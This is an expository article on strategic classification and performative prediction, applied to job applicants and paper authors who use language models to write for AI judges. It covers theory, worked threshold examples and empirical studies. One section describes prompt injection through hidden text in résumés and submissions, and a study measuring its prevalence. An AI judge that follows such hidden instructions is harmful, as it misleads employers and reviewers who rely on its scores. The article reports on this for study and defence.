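# Strategic classification and applicants who write for AI judges

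## Applicants who write for an AI judge

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when people know something about the rule and change what they submit in response. Performative prediction is a more general theory of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. Both belong to machine learning and draw on economics, where economists noticed much earlier that people adapt to the tests that determine their prospects. Both theories apply directly to a situation that has become common since about 2023, in which a large language model scores a piece of writing and the writer, who would benefit from a high score, can have another language model rewrite the text in seconds.

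Hiring is one such situation. An employer publishes a job description, applicants send a CV and often a cover letter, and a model scores each application against the description. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, recreated this process with eleven models that wrote cover letters and nine that scored them. They took fifty real CVs for each of ten real job advertisements, and the scoring models rated every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. The employer chooses the model and writes its instructions, but everything the model receives about a candidate comes from documents the candidate supplied.

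Peer review of scientific papers has the same structure, with the author in the place of the job seeker. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which converted each paper to plain text and examined its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, using code and web searches. It then drafted, criticised and revised a review. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. AAAI's call for papers for the 2027 conference keeps that limit and leaves decisions to humans alone. AI reviewers that award scores are therefore still mostly confined to experiments. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich,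 2026), for instance, had six models review 984 papers and give each an overall rating. The case for giving AI a larger role is growing, though. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many applicants and employers use AI. *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026), a report from the US National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), found that 46% of graduating seniors had used AI in their job search. The figure was 33% a year earlier, according to NACE's *Student Attitudes*, and nearly two-thirds of those users had help with a cover letter. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI in recruiting.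 That figure includes interview scheduling and placing job advertisements, so the share of employers that use AI to score résumés must be lower.

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10% of scholarly papers from 2024 show signs of language model use. Reviewers also use language models, with or without permission. ICML 2026, another large conference, forbade AI to some reviewers and let others use it to understand papers and polish their own prose. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the first group and 91.5% of the second said they had used a language model. In the second group, 36.5% admitted at least one use that the rules excluded, a category that includes asking the model to assess the paper or write the review. So some authors' papers are already judged by AI without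 the organisers' approval.

### How an AI judge reaches a score

An AI judge is a language model that scores or ranks submitted texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the samples to evaluate and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a few graded examples. The judge returns a score or label for one sample, a preference between two, and either a full ranking or the best sample when there are more.

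A résumé screener works roughly as follows. The employer writes a prompt that contains the job description, the criteria and a request for a rating in a fixed format. Software extracts the text of the application and adds it to the prompt. The model converts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It generates its answer, including the rating, one token at a time. Software then extracts the rating, and may average several runs because the output varies. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening for Indian jobs, submitted each résumé to each model twenty times, even with the randomness setting at zero.

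An older kind of scoring formula uses fields such as years of experience or highest degree, so two résumés with the same entries get the same score regardless of phrasing. An AI judge doesn't have to extract such fields first. It receives facts and phrasing in one sequence, and any difference in that sequence can shift the probabilities that determine the rating. This sensitivity is partly useful, since a clear sentence makes a real qualification easier to identify, but some of it is unrelated to merit. Al Masoud and colleagues point to position bias, in which the order of the candidates affects the outcome. When Pagan and colleagues gave the same candidate letters written by different models, average scores moved by up to about half a point either way, and they traced the differences to cues such as readability and closeness to the wording of the advertisement.

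### Four changes an applicant can make

An applicant who wants a higher score can reword true facts, select and emphasise some of them, invent new ones, or add text addressed to the AI judge. These tactics differ in honesty and in what still deters applicants from using them now that a model can do the writing.

Rewording changes an application's sentences but not its claims. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,484 résumés from before the spread of language models. The researchers had models write a new opening summary for each résumé and left the work history, skills and education unchanged. This design probably still allows a little selection, because a new summary can put different facts first. Rewording is honest, and institutions increasingly treat it that way. AAAI, for example, lets authors use generative AI to prepare a manuscript and holds them responsible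 for the result. Applicants used to spend an evening rewording their applications or pay an editor to do it. Pagan and colleagues included two small models to represent applicants without a paid subscription, who can run such a model on a laptop for free.

Applicants also select which parts of their record to include and which to put first. A job seeker with ten years of mixed experience puts the two relevant years at the top and leaves out a short, unhappy job. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on inferring seniority from résumés, notes that applicants often use positive framing or embellishment. Readers expect this and don't take a one-page résumé for a full record. The standard in science is stricter. An author may lead with the best result, but one who leaves out the failed experiments has misreported the work, even if every remaining sentence is true. A language model makes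 selection quick too, since it can match a long career history to each advertisement. The applicant's own record still limits what can be selected, so someone who has never managed anyone has no management experience to emphasize.

Invention removes that limit, and it is plainly dishonest. Typing "led a team of twelve" takes no longer than typing "worked in a team of twelve", so the deterrent is the risk that an interviewer, a referee or a later reader will find out. That risk largely remains with language models, though they make it easier to keep a false account fluent and consistent. In their experiments on papers, Hatzel and colleagues tested cosmetic editing as well as an adversarial setting that allowed the editing model to fabricate evidence and better results. Invention can also happen by accident. The résumé researchers let their models rewrite only the summary, partly because a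 model free to rewrite the job history might have introduced factual errors. An applicant who pastes in a rewrite without checking it runs the same risk.

The fourth change exploits the fact that an AI judge receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text in the same stream, and may follow instructions found in either. Security researchers call inserting instructions this way prompt injection. The inserted text is usually hidden from human readers, in tiny type or white letters on a white page, but software still extracts it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used detectors to search 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of those cases contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or made-up experience. The estimate comes with caveats. The recruiting-software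 company hireEZ supplied the résumés and one of the researchers, and has built the detectors into its products. The manual check of the detectors also covered only a small sample.

Hidden text is deceptive even when the skills in it are real, because it gives the employer's staff and model different documents. It takes almost no effort to add, but as with invented claims, the applicant risks a penalty if it is discovered. AAAI's penalties for injection attacks on its review system range from rejection without review to bans of several years. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers of ICML 2026 themselves used prompt injections to catch reviewers who broke the conference's AI rules, and identified several hundred reviews.

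Because rewriting now takes little effort, an applicant can run a private copy of the judging process and use the result to revise the text before submitting it. Hatzel and colleagues automated this for papers. One model reviewed a submission, an editing model revised it in response, and the cycle ran ten times. The private copy is imperfect because the applicant may not know which model or prompt the real judge uses, but no author could have asked a human referee for ten practice reviews.

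The number of applications also grows. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that the average job post on Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, drew about 29 applications before language models and about 63 after. Other changes in the market may account for part of the rise. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that after Freelancer added its own AI letter writer in April 2023, 64.6% of eligible users tried it, and 16.8% of all cover letters involved it. AAAI has seen enough similar behaviour in science to forbid authors from submitting near-identical papers, reworded by a model, to improve their chances of acceptance.

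### Goodhart's law and two theories of response

This general worry is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the law with school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school began to admit children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody would read, and the number would soon predict very little.

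A cover letter that answers the advertisement point by point may have served employers much as the books did. Writing one took effort and some understanding of the job, so it carried information about the writer beyond its contents. A model can now write the same letter for anyone. Gaming means making changes that raise a score without changing the quality being judged. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word for methods that break no rule, but an invented degree has the same effect on the score's meaning. Goodhart's law is imprecise. It doesn't predict how far or how fast a measure will decay, and it doesn't hold everywhere. A typing test, for example, remains a good measure of typing when candidates practise for it. A more precise prediction requires knowing what people can change, how much effort or money that takes, and what the scorer does next.

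Strategic classification describes how applicants respond to a scoring rule in a single round. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the scorer first publishes a rule. Applicants then alter their submissions only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The scorer wants to judge applicants correctly as they were before any changes. Because the scorer knows how much money or effort each change takes, it can predict who will alter their submission and by how much, and choose a rule that allows for this. For example, a school that selects applicants by how many books they own can raise the number it requires if it knows the price of books. The model fits AI judges imperfectly because employers seldom publish their prompts. A harder problem is that if a change takes almost no money or effort for anyone, raising the bar on whatever it affects won't stop anyone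 from meeting it.

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models that can change the population they describe. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. Strategic classification derives this change from individuals' choices, while performative prediction allows the data to depend on the model in any way, whether or not anyone is acting strategically. It is particularly suited to studying models that are retrained repeatedly. An employer who trains a new screener each year on last year's applications is using texts that people wrote for the previous screener, and the next applicants will write for the new one. Theorists study whether retraining eventually stops changing the screener's rule and, if so, whether the final rule is also a good one.

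### Strategic applicants and adversaries

Research on adversarial attacks assumes an attacker who alters an input so that a model gets it wrong, and whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Early work on spam filters and intrusion detection often treated the problem as zero-sum in this way. Hardt and colleagues thought this approach fit their problem poorly, because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

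Applicants stop changing an application when a further change isn't worth it to them, whereas a researcher testing a model's robustness looks for the most damaging change within some limit, whether or not any real person would want to make it. Screening applicants also differs from filtering spam, where stopping every attacker counts as success. A screener that rejected everyone who had used AI on a cover letter would lose many of the people the employer hoped to hire, and some of the rewritten letters would have described the applicants' skills more accurately than the originals.

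The two lines of research overlap on hidden text. Zhang and colleagues model an applicant who uses it as an attacker, as in computer security. That description suits the method, but the motive may still be an ordinary applicant's. A competent programmer might hide a list of genuine skills because they fear a keyword filter will miss them. Hiding text at least leaves a trace. One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built compares the page as a person would see it with the text that software extracts from it, and flags anything that appears only in the extracted text. Such a comparison can't help with an honest rewrite, because the person and the software receive exactly the same words.

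## The game between the applicant and the scorer

Hardt and colleagues' one-round model is a game between Jury, the scorer, and Contestant, who stands for the whole population of applicants. Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects every possible submission. Contestant then decides, for each applicant, whether to replace the original submission *x* with a different one, *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)* that both players know. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The order matters because Jury can't change the rule after seeing the applications.

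An applicant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. The applicant's best response is the change with the greatest benefit minus cost. An applicant whose original submission already passes leaves it alone. Any other applicant finds the lowest-cost submission that would pass and switches to it if the switch costs less than 2. Otherwise, the applicant changes nothing. So no applicant makes a change that falls short of acceptance or goes further than acceptance requires. An applicant's reach is the set of submissions they can produce at a cost of less than 2.

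The scorer's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly. Hardt and colleagues compare the decision on the revised submission with the true label of the original one, *h(x)*. An unqualified applicant who gets in by revising therefore counts as an error, while a qualified applicant who has to revise to get in counts as a success, however burdensome the revision was. The commitment solution is the rule that gives the scorer the highest payoff once every applicant has responded to it.

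### Easy and hard cost functions

The difficulty of finding the commitment solution depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form *c(x, y)* = max{0, *c₂(y)* − *c₁(x)*}, where *c₁* depends only on the starting point and *c₂* only on the destination. In the simplest case, *c₁* and *c₂* are the same function, such as the total price of a given number of books. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 then pays for 50 more, and a family that wants to show fewer than it owns pays nothing.

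Separable costs let the scorer ignore nearly all of the rules it could write. Under any rule, all applicants who need to revise will aim for the same accepted submission, the one with the lowest *c₂*, because *c₂(y)* doesn't depend on where they start. The scorer could also accept any submission with a higher *c₂* without changing who gets in. It can therefore do just as well with a threshold *s*, accepting every submission whose *c₂* is at least *s*. The applicants who get in are then those with *c₁(x)* above *s* − 2. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes a sample of applicants with known labels, works out how many errors each relevant threshold would cause after everyone has responded, and keeps the threshold with the fewest.

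The scorer doesn't need a large sample, even if the true line between qualified and unqualified applicants is very complicated. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using a strategic version of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data a family of rules needs. This dimension is the largest number of applicants for whom the rules in the family can produce every possible combination of decisions. Under separable costs it never exceeds 2, whatever family the scorer starts with, because the applicants' responses erase the finer distinctions.

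The algorithm is guaranteed only to get close to the best accuracy that any rule can achieve against applicants who respond to it, and that accuracy may be poor. The outcome depends only on *c₁*, so the scorer can sort applicants only by how hard their starting position is to reach. The scorer can't use a feature that anyone can change without effort, however well it predicted quality before applicants began to respond.

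No such shortcut exists for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the scorer already knows every applicant's true label. A method that always solved this problem quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Their proof needs only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5. A change is worth making at 1.5 but not at 2.5, so accepting one submission also admits everyone who can change theirs to match it at a cost of 1.5, whether or not they are qualified. The scorer has to choose among many overlapping groups of this kind, and the proof shows that a well-known hard problem in logic can be rewritten as such a choice. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular employer's problem may be much easier.

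Later researchers often ignore how hard each change is and record only which changes an applicant can make. They draw a manipulation graph, in which each possible submission is a point and an arrow runs from *x* to *y* if an applicant who starts at *x* can submit *y*. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that a family of rules that a scorer can learn from ordinary data remains learnable when applicants respond, provided that no applicant has more than a fixed number *k* of possible moves. If the scorer knows the graph, the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Without a limit on *k*, even very simple families can become impossible to learn.

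That condition matters for text because a language model gives each applicant an enormous number of moves. If it offers twenty wordings for each of the fifteen sentences in a letter, there are 20¹⁵ possible letters, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. The base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 65, which is manageable for a scorer with plenty of data. But Cohen and colleagues also study a scorer that decides as applicants arrive and sees each submission only after the applicant has revised it. If such a scorer doesn't randomise, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* itself. An employer who reads finished applications is closer to this second case.

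Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users post tips about local places. Half of the tips were spam. The researchers used 15 features, such as the number of links, phone numbers and words, and roughly estimated how hard each would be for a spammer to change. Adding words is easy, but removing a link is harder because the message then earns less. They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that makes no allowance for gaming. Their algorithm was more accurate once spammers gamed even a little, even when the researchers deliberately gave it somewhat wrong estimates of how hard the features were to change.

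The researchers calculated the spammers' responses in this test rather than observing real ones. Job applicants also have less to lose than spammers do by changing their text. A spam message is useless without its link, so the spammer has to keep it. A cover letter usually only needs to win an interview, so its writer gives up little by letting a model replace every sentence.

### An example with scores from 0 to 100

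The following illustration, which is not from any of the papers cited here, shows how accuracy changes as raising a score takes less effort. Applicants' original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the 40% who start at 60 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 2, as before. Each point an applicant adds to their score takes a fixed amount of effort and doesn't make them any better at the job.

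If each point added to a score takes 0.1 off an applicant's payoff, applicants will add up to 20 points to get in. A scorer that ignores this and accepts everyone at 60 or above also admits those who started between 40 and 60, so its accuracy is 80%. A scorer that anticipates it sets the threshold at 80, which only applicants who started at 60 or above will reach, and accuracy returns to 100%. (The few applicants exactly on a boundary make no difference.) Qualified applicants who started below 80 now have to raise their scores to get in, but the scorer's payoff doesn't include what they lose by doing so.

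The same adjustment works up to a reach of 40 points. Beyond that, the scorer would need a threshold above the maximum score of 100, so the best threshold it can set is 100. With a reach of 50 points, everyone who started above 50 can score 100, including the tenth of all applicants who started between 50 and 60 and aren't qualified. Accuracy is then 90%. In general, for a reach between 40 and 100 points, accuracy in per cent is 140 minus the reach. At a reach of 80 points, accuracy is 60%, which the scorer could also achieve by rejecting everyone. With any longer reach, rejecting everyone is more accurate.

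| Price per point | Reach in points | Best rule | Accuracy of best rule | Accuracy if the threshold stays at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | accept at 80 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 40 | accept at 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 50 | accept at 100 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 80 | accept at 100, or reject everyone | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 200 | reject everyone | 60% | 40% |

The upper limit of the scale matters a lot here. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) cite a known result for the standard model, in which features have no upper limit and the rule uses their weighted sum. In that model, the scorer's best possible accuracy is exactly the same whether or not applicants respond to the rule. The scorer can always raise the threshold, and applicants keep their order because they can all raise their scores by the same maximum amount. An AI judge that awards marks from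 1 to 10 does have an upper limit, and in practice so does the quality of a one-page letter, which can't be improved further after some number of revisions.

### Keeping the rule secret

The model's first premise is that applicants know the scoring rule. Hardt and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy as a defence, because information about a rule may leak, outsiders can often work it out from past decisions, and in some settings the law requires disclosure. They allow that some problems may need secrecy. In Germany, a project called OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate their data so that it could reconstruct the secret formula behind the country's main credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of what secrecy leads to. People who can't see a rule try to learn it, and then they respond to whatever they have learned.

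Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the scorer's error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. A small mistake in the estimate can produce a large price. In the 0-to-100 example, suppose reach is 20 points and the true threshold is 80, but applicants believe the threshold is 78. Those who started between 58 and 78 revise until they score exactly 78, and those who started between 78 and 80 see no need to revise. The scorer rejects both groups. Every qualified applicant who started below 80 therefore fails, and accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, although the believed rule and the true one disagree about only 2% of the original submissions. Overestimating the threshold does less damage. If applicants believe it is 82, only those who started between 60 and 62 give up, and accuracy is 98%.

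The scorer does worse in this example because it can no longer predict what applicants will do. The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps the scorer, because applicants' mistakes sometimes correct the scorer's. In experiments with loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy most harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer past decisions to learn from.

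*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a scorer that keeps revising its rule as applicants arrive one by one. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the scorer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of different originals that applicants can turn into the same submission. This second multiplier arises because hiding the rule makes rejections less informative. Under a published rule, applicants who can't get in have no reason to revise, so the scorer sees their originals and learns from them. Applicants who are guessing at the rule may revise and still be rejected, and the scorer then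 can't tell which original the submission came from. Language models can turn a great many different drafts into much the same letter. These are worst-case results for scorers that don't randomise, so they don't show what an employer should expect in an ordinary year.

The best field evidence is more favourable to secrecy. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. Only some participants learned how the rule worked. Disclosure cut the predictive performance of standard rules by an average of 23%, but by only about 8% for rules that took into account how hard each behaviour was to change. Secrecy therefore helped the scorer, but most of its benefit disappeared once the rule allowed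 for gaming. I find this more informative than the worst-case bounds about how much ordinary people exploit a rule they know, though it concerns phone habits and not prose.

A scorer can also disclose part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld have it announce several possible rules and privately choose one. An employer might say that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate who wants to be safe has to prepare for both. In an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a fully disclosed rule that took gaming into account was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised the figure to 94.5%, and three raised it to 99.2%. Too much ambiguity, however, also discourages qualified people from making changes they need. The approach depends on applicants who insist on certainty and find it hard to satisfy every rule at once. The second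 condition is doubtful for a cover letter, since an applicant can tell a language model to cover problem-solving and algorithms in the same paragraph.

An AI judge is harder to keep secret than a bank's credit formula. The formula exists only inside the bank, but Pagan and colleagues point out that applicants and employers now choose from the same range of language-model products. Applicants who test a letter before submitting it may therefore be using the same model that will judge it. The employer's instructions and threshold remain hidden, but much of the score depends on the model's training, and anyone with an account can probe that as often as they like. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models this kind of learning with simulated applicants who start with several candidate rules and revise their beliefs after each decision they observe. If the decisions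 are enough to identify the rule, accuracy should end up the same as under full disclosure.

Effortless rewriting also weakens one argument for openness. In the example with the mistaken threshold of 78, qualified applicants failed because they stopped once they thought they had done enough. Applicants who can keep improving a letter without effort have no reason to stop there. An employer that hides its threshold from applicants with language models should therefore expect fewer near misses than Ghalme and colleagues' analysis suggests, and more letters that are as polished as the model can make them.

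### Mistakes about costs

The scorer in the example needs to know that a point costs 0.1 in order to set the threshold at 80. If a point actually costs 0.05, applicants can raise their scores by 40 points, and accuracy falls to 80%. If it costs 0.025, everyone can reach the threshold, and accuracy falls to 40%. Underestimating the cost also reduces accuracy, but by less. If a point costs 0.2, applicants can raise their scores by only 10 points, and the scorer wrongly rejects the qualified applicants who started between 60 and 70.

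Real scoring rules use many features, which can make mistakes about costs far more damaging. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for a broad class of cost functions, even a slight misjudgement can, in the worst case, leave the scorer with trivial accuracy. They suggest that the scorer list the cost functions it considers possible and choose the rule with the best worst-case result across that list. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm coped well with wrong costs in the spam test, but that test added moderate errors to one dataset, whereas the proof concerns the most harmful error possible.

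The Kenyan experiment shows that the cost of manipulating a behaviour can be measured. Björkegren and colleagues offered participants money to change one behaviour at a time, such as making more calls in a week, and inferred the cost from how much the behaviour changed. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than its variability. An employer who tried this with cover letters would find that the cost changes over time. An estimate based on applications written in 2022, when a better letter still took an evening, would have been badly wrong two years later.

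An applicant with no other offers will go to more trouble than one with three, and changing an application is easier for someone who can afford a good model. Sundaram and colleagues allow for both kinds of difference. For rules that add up weighted features, they find that differences in how much people want acceptance don't make learning harder, provided that the same change is equally hard for everyone. If that difficulty can vary freely from person to person, no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough to learn a good rule, even with only two features.

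### Do applicants find the best response?

People are often bad at the optimisation assumed in the theory. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to advise a relative who was applying to college. Each participant saw a chart with the true weight of every feature and had ten hours to divide between a résumé and a cover letter. Some versions added an interview and a LinkedIn profile. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal division. When the weights were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. Most of the others spent too little time on the most important feature and too much on the least important one.

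Clumsy gaming by applicants sometimes helps the scorer, but Ebrahimi and colleagues show that it can also hurt the scorer, because qualified applicants misjudge the rule too. If these errors keep more qualified than unqualified people below the threshold, the scorer would be better off with applicants who were better at gaming.

Applicants might have a language model do the optimising. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the theoretical response with advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, and asked the models how each person should divide their effort between features, without giving them the scoring rule. In hiring, the theoretical response raised the average score by 0.273 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following GPT-5's advice raised it by 0.312, GPT-4o's by 0.212 and GPT-4.1's by 0.160.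 GPT-5's advice could beat the supposedly optimal response because these figures measure only the score, while the theoretical applicant stops when a higher score isn't worth the extra effort. The models also spread effort more widely. The theoretical applicant worked almost entirely on computer skills, while the models also recommended further education.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who take a model's advice. That holds in most of their settings but not for loan applications, where the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095 and none of the models raised them by more than 0.010. The theoretical applicant put most of its effort into changing the number of real-estate loans, apparently because of a peculiarity in the scoring rule that an adviser without access to the rule had little chance of guessing. Advice from a model seems to work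 well when the rule rewards what a sensible outsider would expect. An AI judge probably fits that description better than a credit formula does, because the judge and the adviser have learned from similar text. The study's models allocated effort but didn't rewrite anything, which also limits how far its results apply to written applications.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) account for human error with prospect theory, which holds that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small probabilities. A scorer designed for perfectly rational applicants can over-defend by raising its threshold to counter gaming that many people never attempt, and so reject qualified applicants who left their submissions alone. It can also under-defend, if people game it more than a rational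 applicant would. Across six datasets, classifiers designed for rational applicants lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when simulated applicants departed from rationality. Lv and colleagues' method did much better in those conditions, but this is weak evidence for it, because the simulated behaviour came from the kind of psychological model that the method assumes.

The 0-to-100 example shows over-defence. Suppose half of the applicants raise their scores by up to 20 points and the other half never revise. A threshold of 80 is right for the first half but rejects everyone in the second half who started between 60 and 80, so accuracy is 90%. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve accuracy. A threshold of 60 instead admits unqualified applicants who raised their scores, and any threshold in between makes some of both errors, which still total 10% of applicants. Language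 models may have made this mixture of applicants more common for now. They remove most of the skill needed for gaming, but fewer than half of the graduating seniors in NACE's 2026 survey had used AI in their job search. An employer that sets its standards for AI-assisted letters will therefore turn away some good candidates who wrote their own.

### Fixed quality

In Hardt and colleagues' game, an applicant can't change the true label *h(x)*. This premise fits an applicant who buys books and doesn't read them, but not one who takes a course that raises both their score and their ability. Cohen and colleagues relax this premise slightly by letting the true label depend on what an applicant can change as well as on where they start. A candidate who could pick up a missing skill in a week may deserve a different label from one who couldn't, even if their first drafts are identical.

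The premise also holds only if an original submission exists. That was a reasonable assumption for the features in the early papers, such as a count of books or phone numbers. But many applicants now give a model their CV and the advertisement and receive a finished letter without writing a draft, so the scorer has no *x* to recover. The label then has to describe the person, and the scorer has to infer it from a text that may have little to do with them.

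## Gaming, real improvement and clearer presentation

A programmer can learn a new language or just add it to a résumé, and get the same score either way. Just adding it is gaming, while learning it is an improvement because it raises the score by raising the quality being judged.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this distinction into a calculation. They compare the average quality of applicants after everyone has responded to a rule *f* with the average before:

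*I(f)* = E[*Y* after responding to *f*] − E[*Y*]

Here *Y* is the quality being judged. A rule counts as encouraging improvement if *I(f)* is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because *I(f)* is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many applicants only game it.

Finding *I(f)* requires knowing what causes what. Their example is a software company that looks at applicants' contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions won't make an applicant more skilled. The company would see a correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

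### Cases that are hard to classify

An accountant may have run a whole company's payroll but mention it only in the middle of a long résumé sentence about office duties. If a language model moves the payroll work to the top and describes it plainly, the score rises without any change in the accountant's ability, so this is gaming by the definitions above. Yet the employer now judges the accountant more accurately. The definitions depend only on whether quality changed, not on whether the score became more accurate. Clearer presentation is a change that leaves quality the same but makes it easier for the scorer to assess.

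Hardt and colleagues' game can't represent the benefit of clearer presentation, because it gives two people with the same clumsy résumé the same true label, so a rewrite can't reveal that one is better qualified. If the label instead depends on the person's qualifications, a useful test of a change is whether an unqualified applicant could make it too. For example, an applicant who has never run a payroll can adopt a more confident tone but can't truthfully claim payroll experience.

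Rewriting an unclear abstract is harder to classify as gaming or improvement, because the answer depends on what the reviewers are judging. AAAI's AI reviews examined presentation, among other things, and on that criterion the rewrite is a real improvement because readers get a better paper. But it doesn't make the research more correct or significant. If the reviewer also judges the research more significant after the rewrite, the reviewer may have finally understood the contribution, been impressed by the prose, or both.

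A cover letter for a writing job is also a sample of the candidate's writing. If the employer wants someone who writes well unaided, having a model write the letter is gaming, even if the candidate is a good writer. If the staff all write with models, a letter written with one is a fair sample, though perhaps not a very informative one. The candidate can't know which case applies unless the employer says so.

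Calling something gaming usually implies disapproval. Miller and colleagues point out that this disapproval normally reflects the interests of whoever runs the system, and that people may have a legitimate claim to some control over a rule used to judge them.

### How a scoring rule directs effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study an applicant who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The scorer can't see how the applicant divides it and sees only features, such as test results, that each rise with effort put into certain activities. The applicant wants the highest possible score, and the scorer wants a rule that makes useful activities the best way to get it.

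Suppose an applicant has ten hours to spend studying statistics or polishing a letter. The employer observes one feature, which is how competent the letter makes the applicant look. An hour of study adds 2 points to this feature and an hour of polishing adds 3, so the applicant spends all ten hours polishing. The employer can't change this by adjusting how much it rewards the feature, as long as a higher value always earns a higher score. If polishing added only 1 point an hour, the applicant would study instead under the same scoring rule.

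Measuring a second feature gives the scorer some influence over whether people game the score or improve. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to both. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but if the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3. If each further hour adds the same number of points, studying remains the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

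If some mix of activities can raise every feature at least as much as an hour of the useful activity would, and do it in less than an hour, then no rule under which higher features earn higher scores can get the applicant to spend any time on the useful activity. Otherwise, such a rule exists, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. In the classroom, replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so some grading scheme can get the student to study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, or 48 minutes in total, and no grading scheme could get the student to study. A scorer that wants several useful activities at once has to apply this test to the whole group, because students may be able to replace the combination in less time even when they can't do so for any one part of it.

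This result assumes that the scorer knows how effort turns into features, that applicants optimise perfectly, and that they all face the same trade-offs. It also applies to scores, while Kleinberg and Raghavan left accept-or-reject decisions as an open question. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to these decisions and to applicants who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what.

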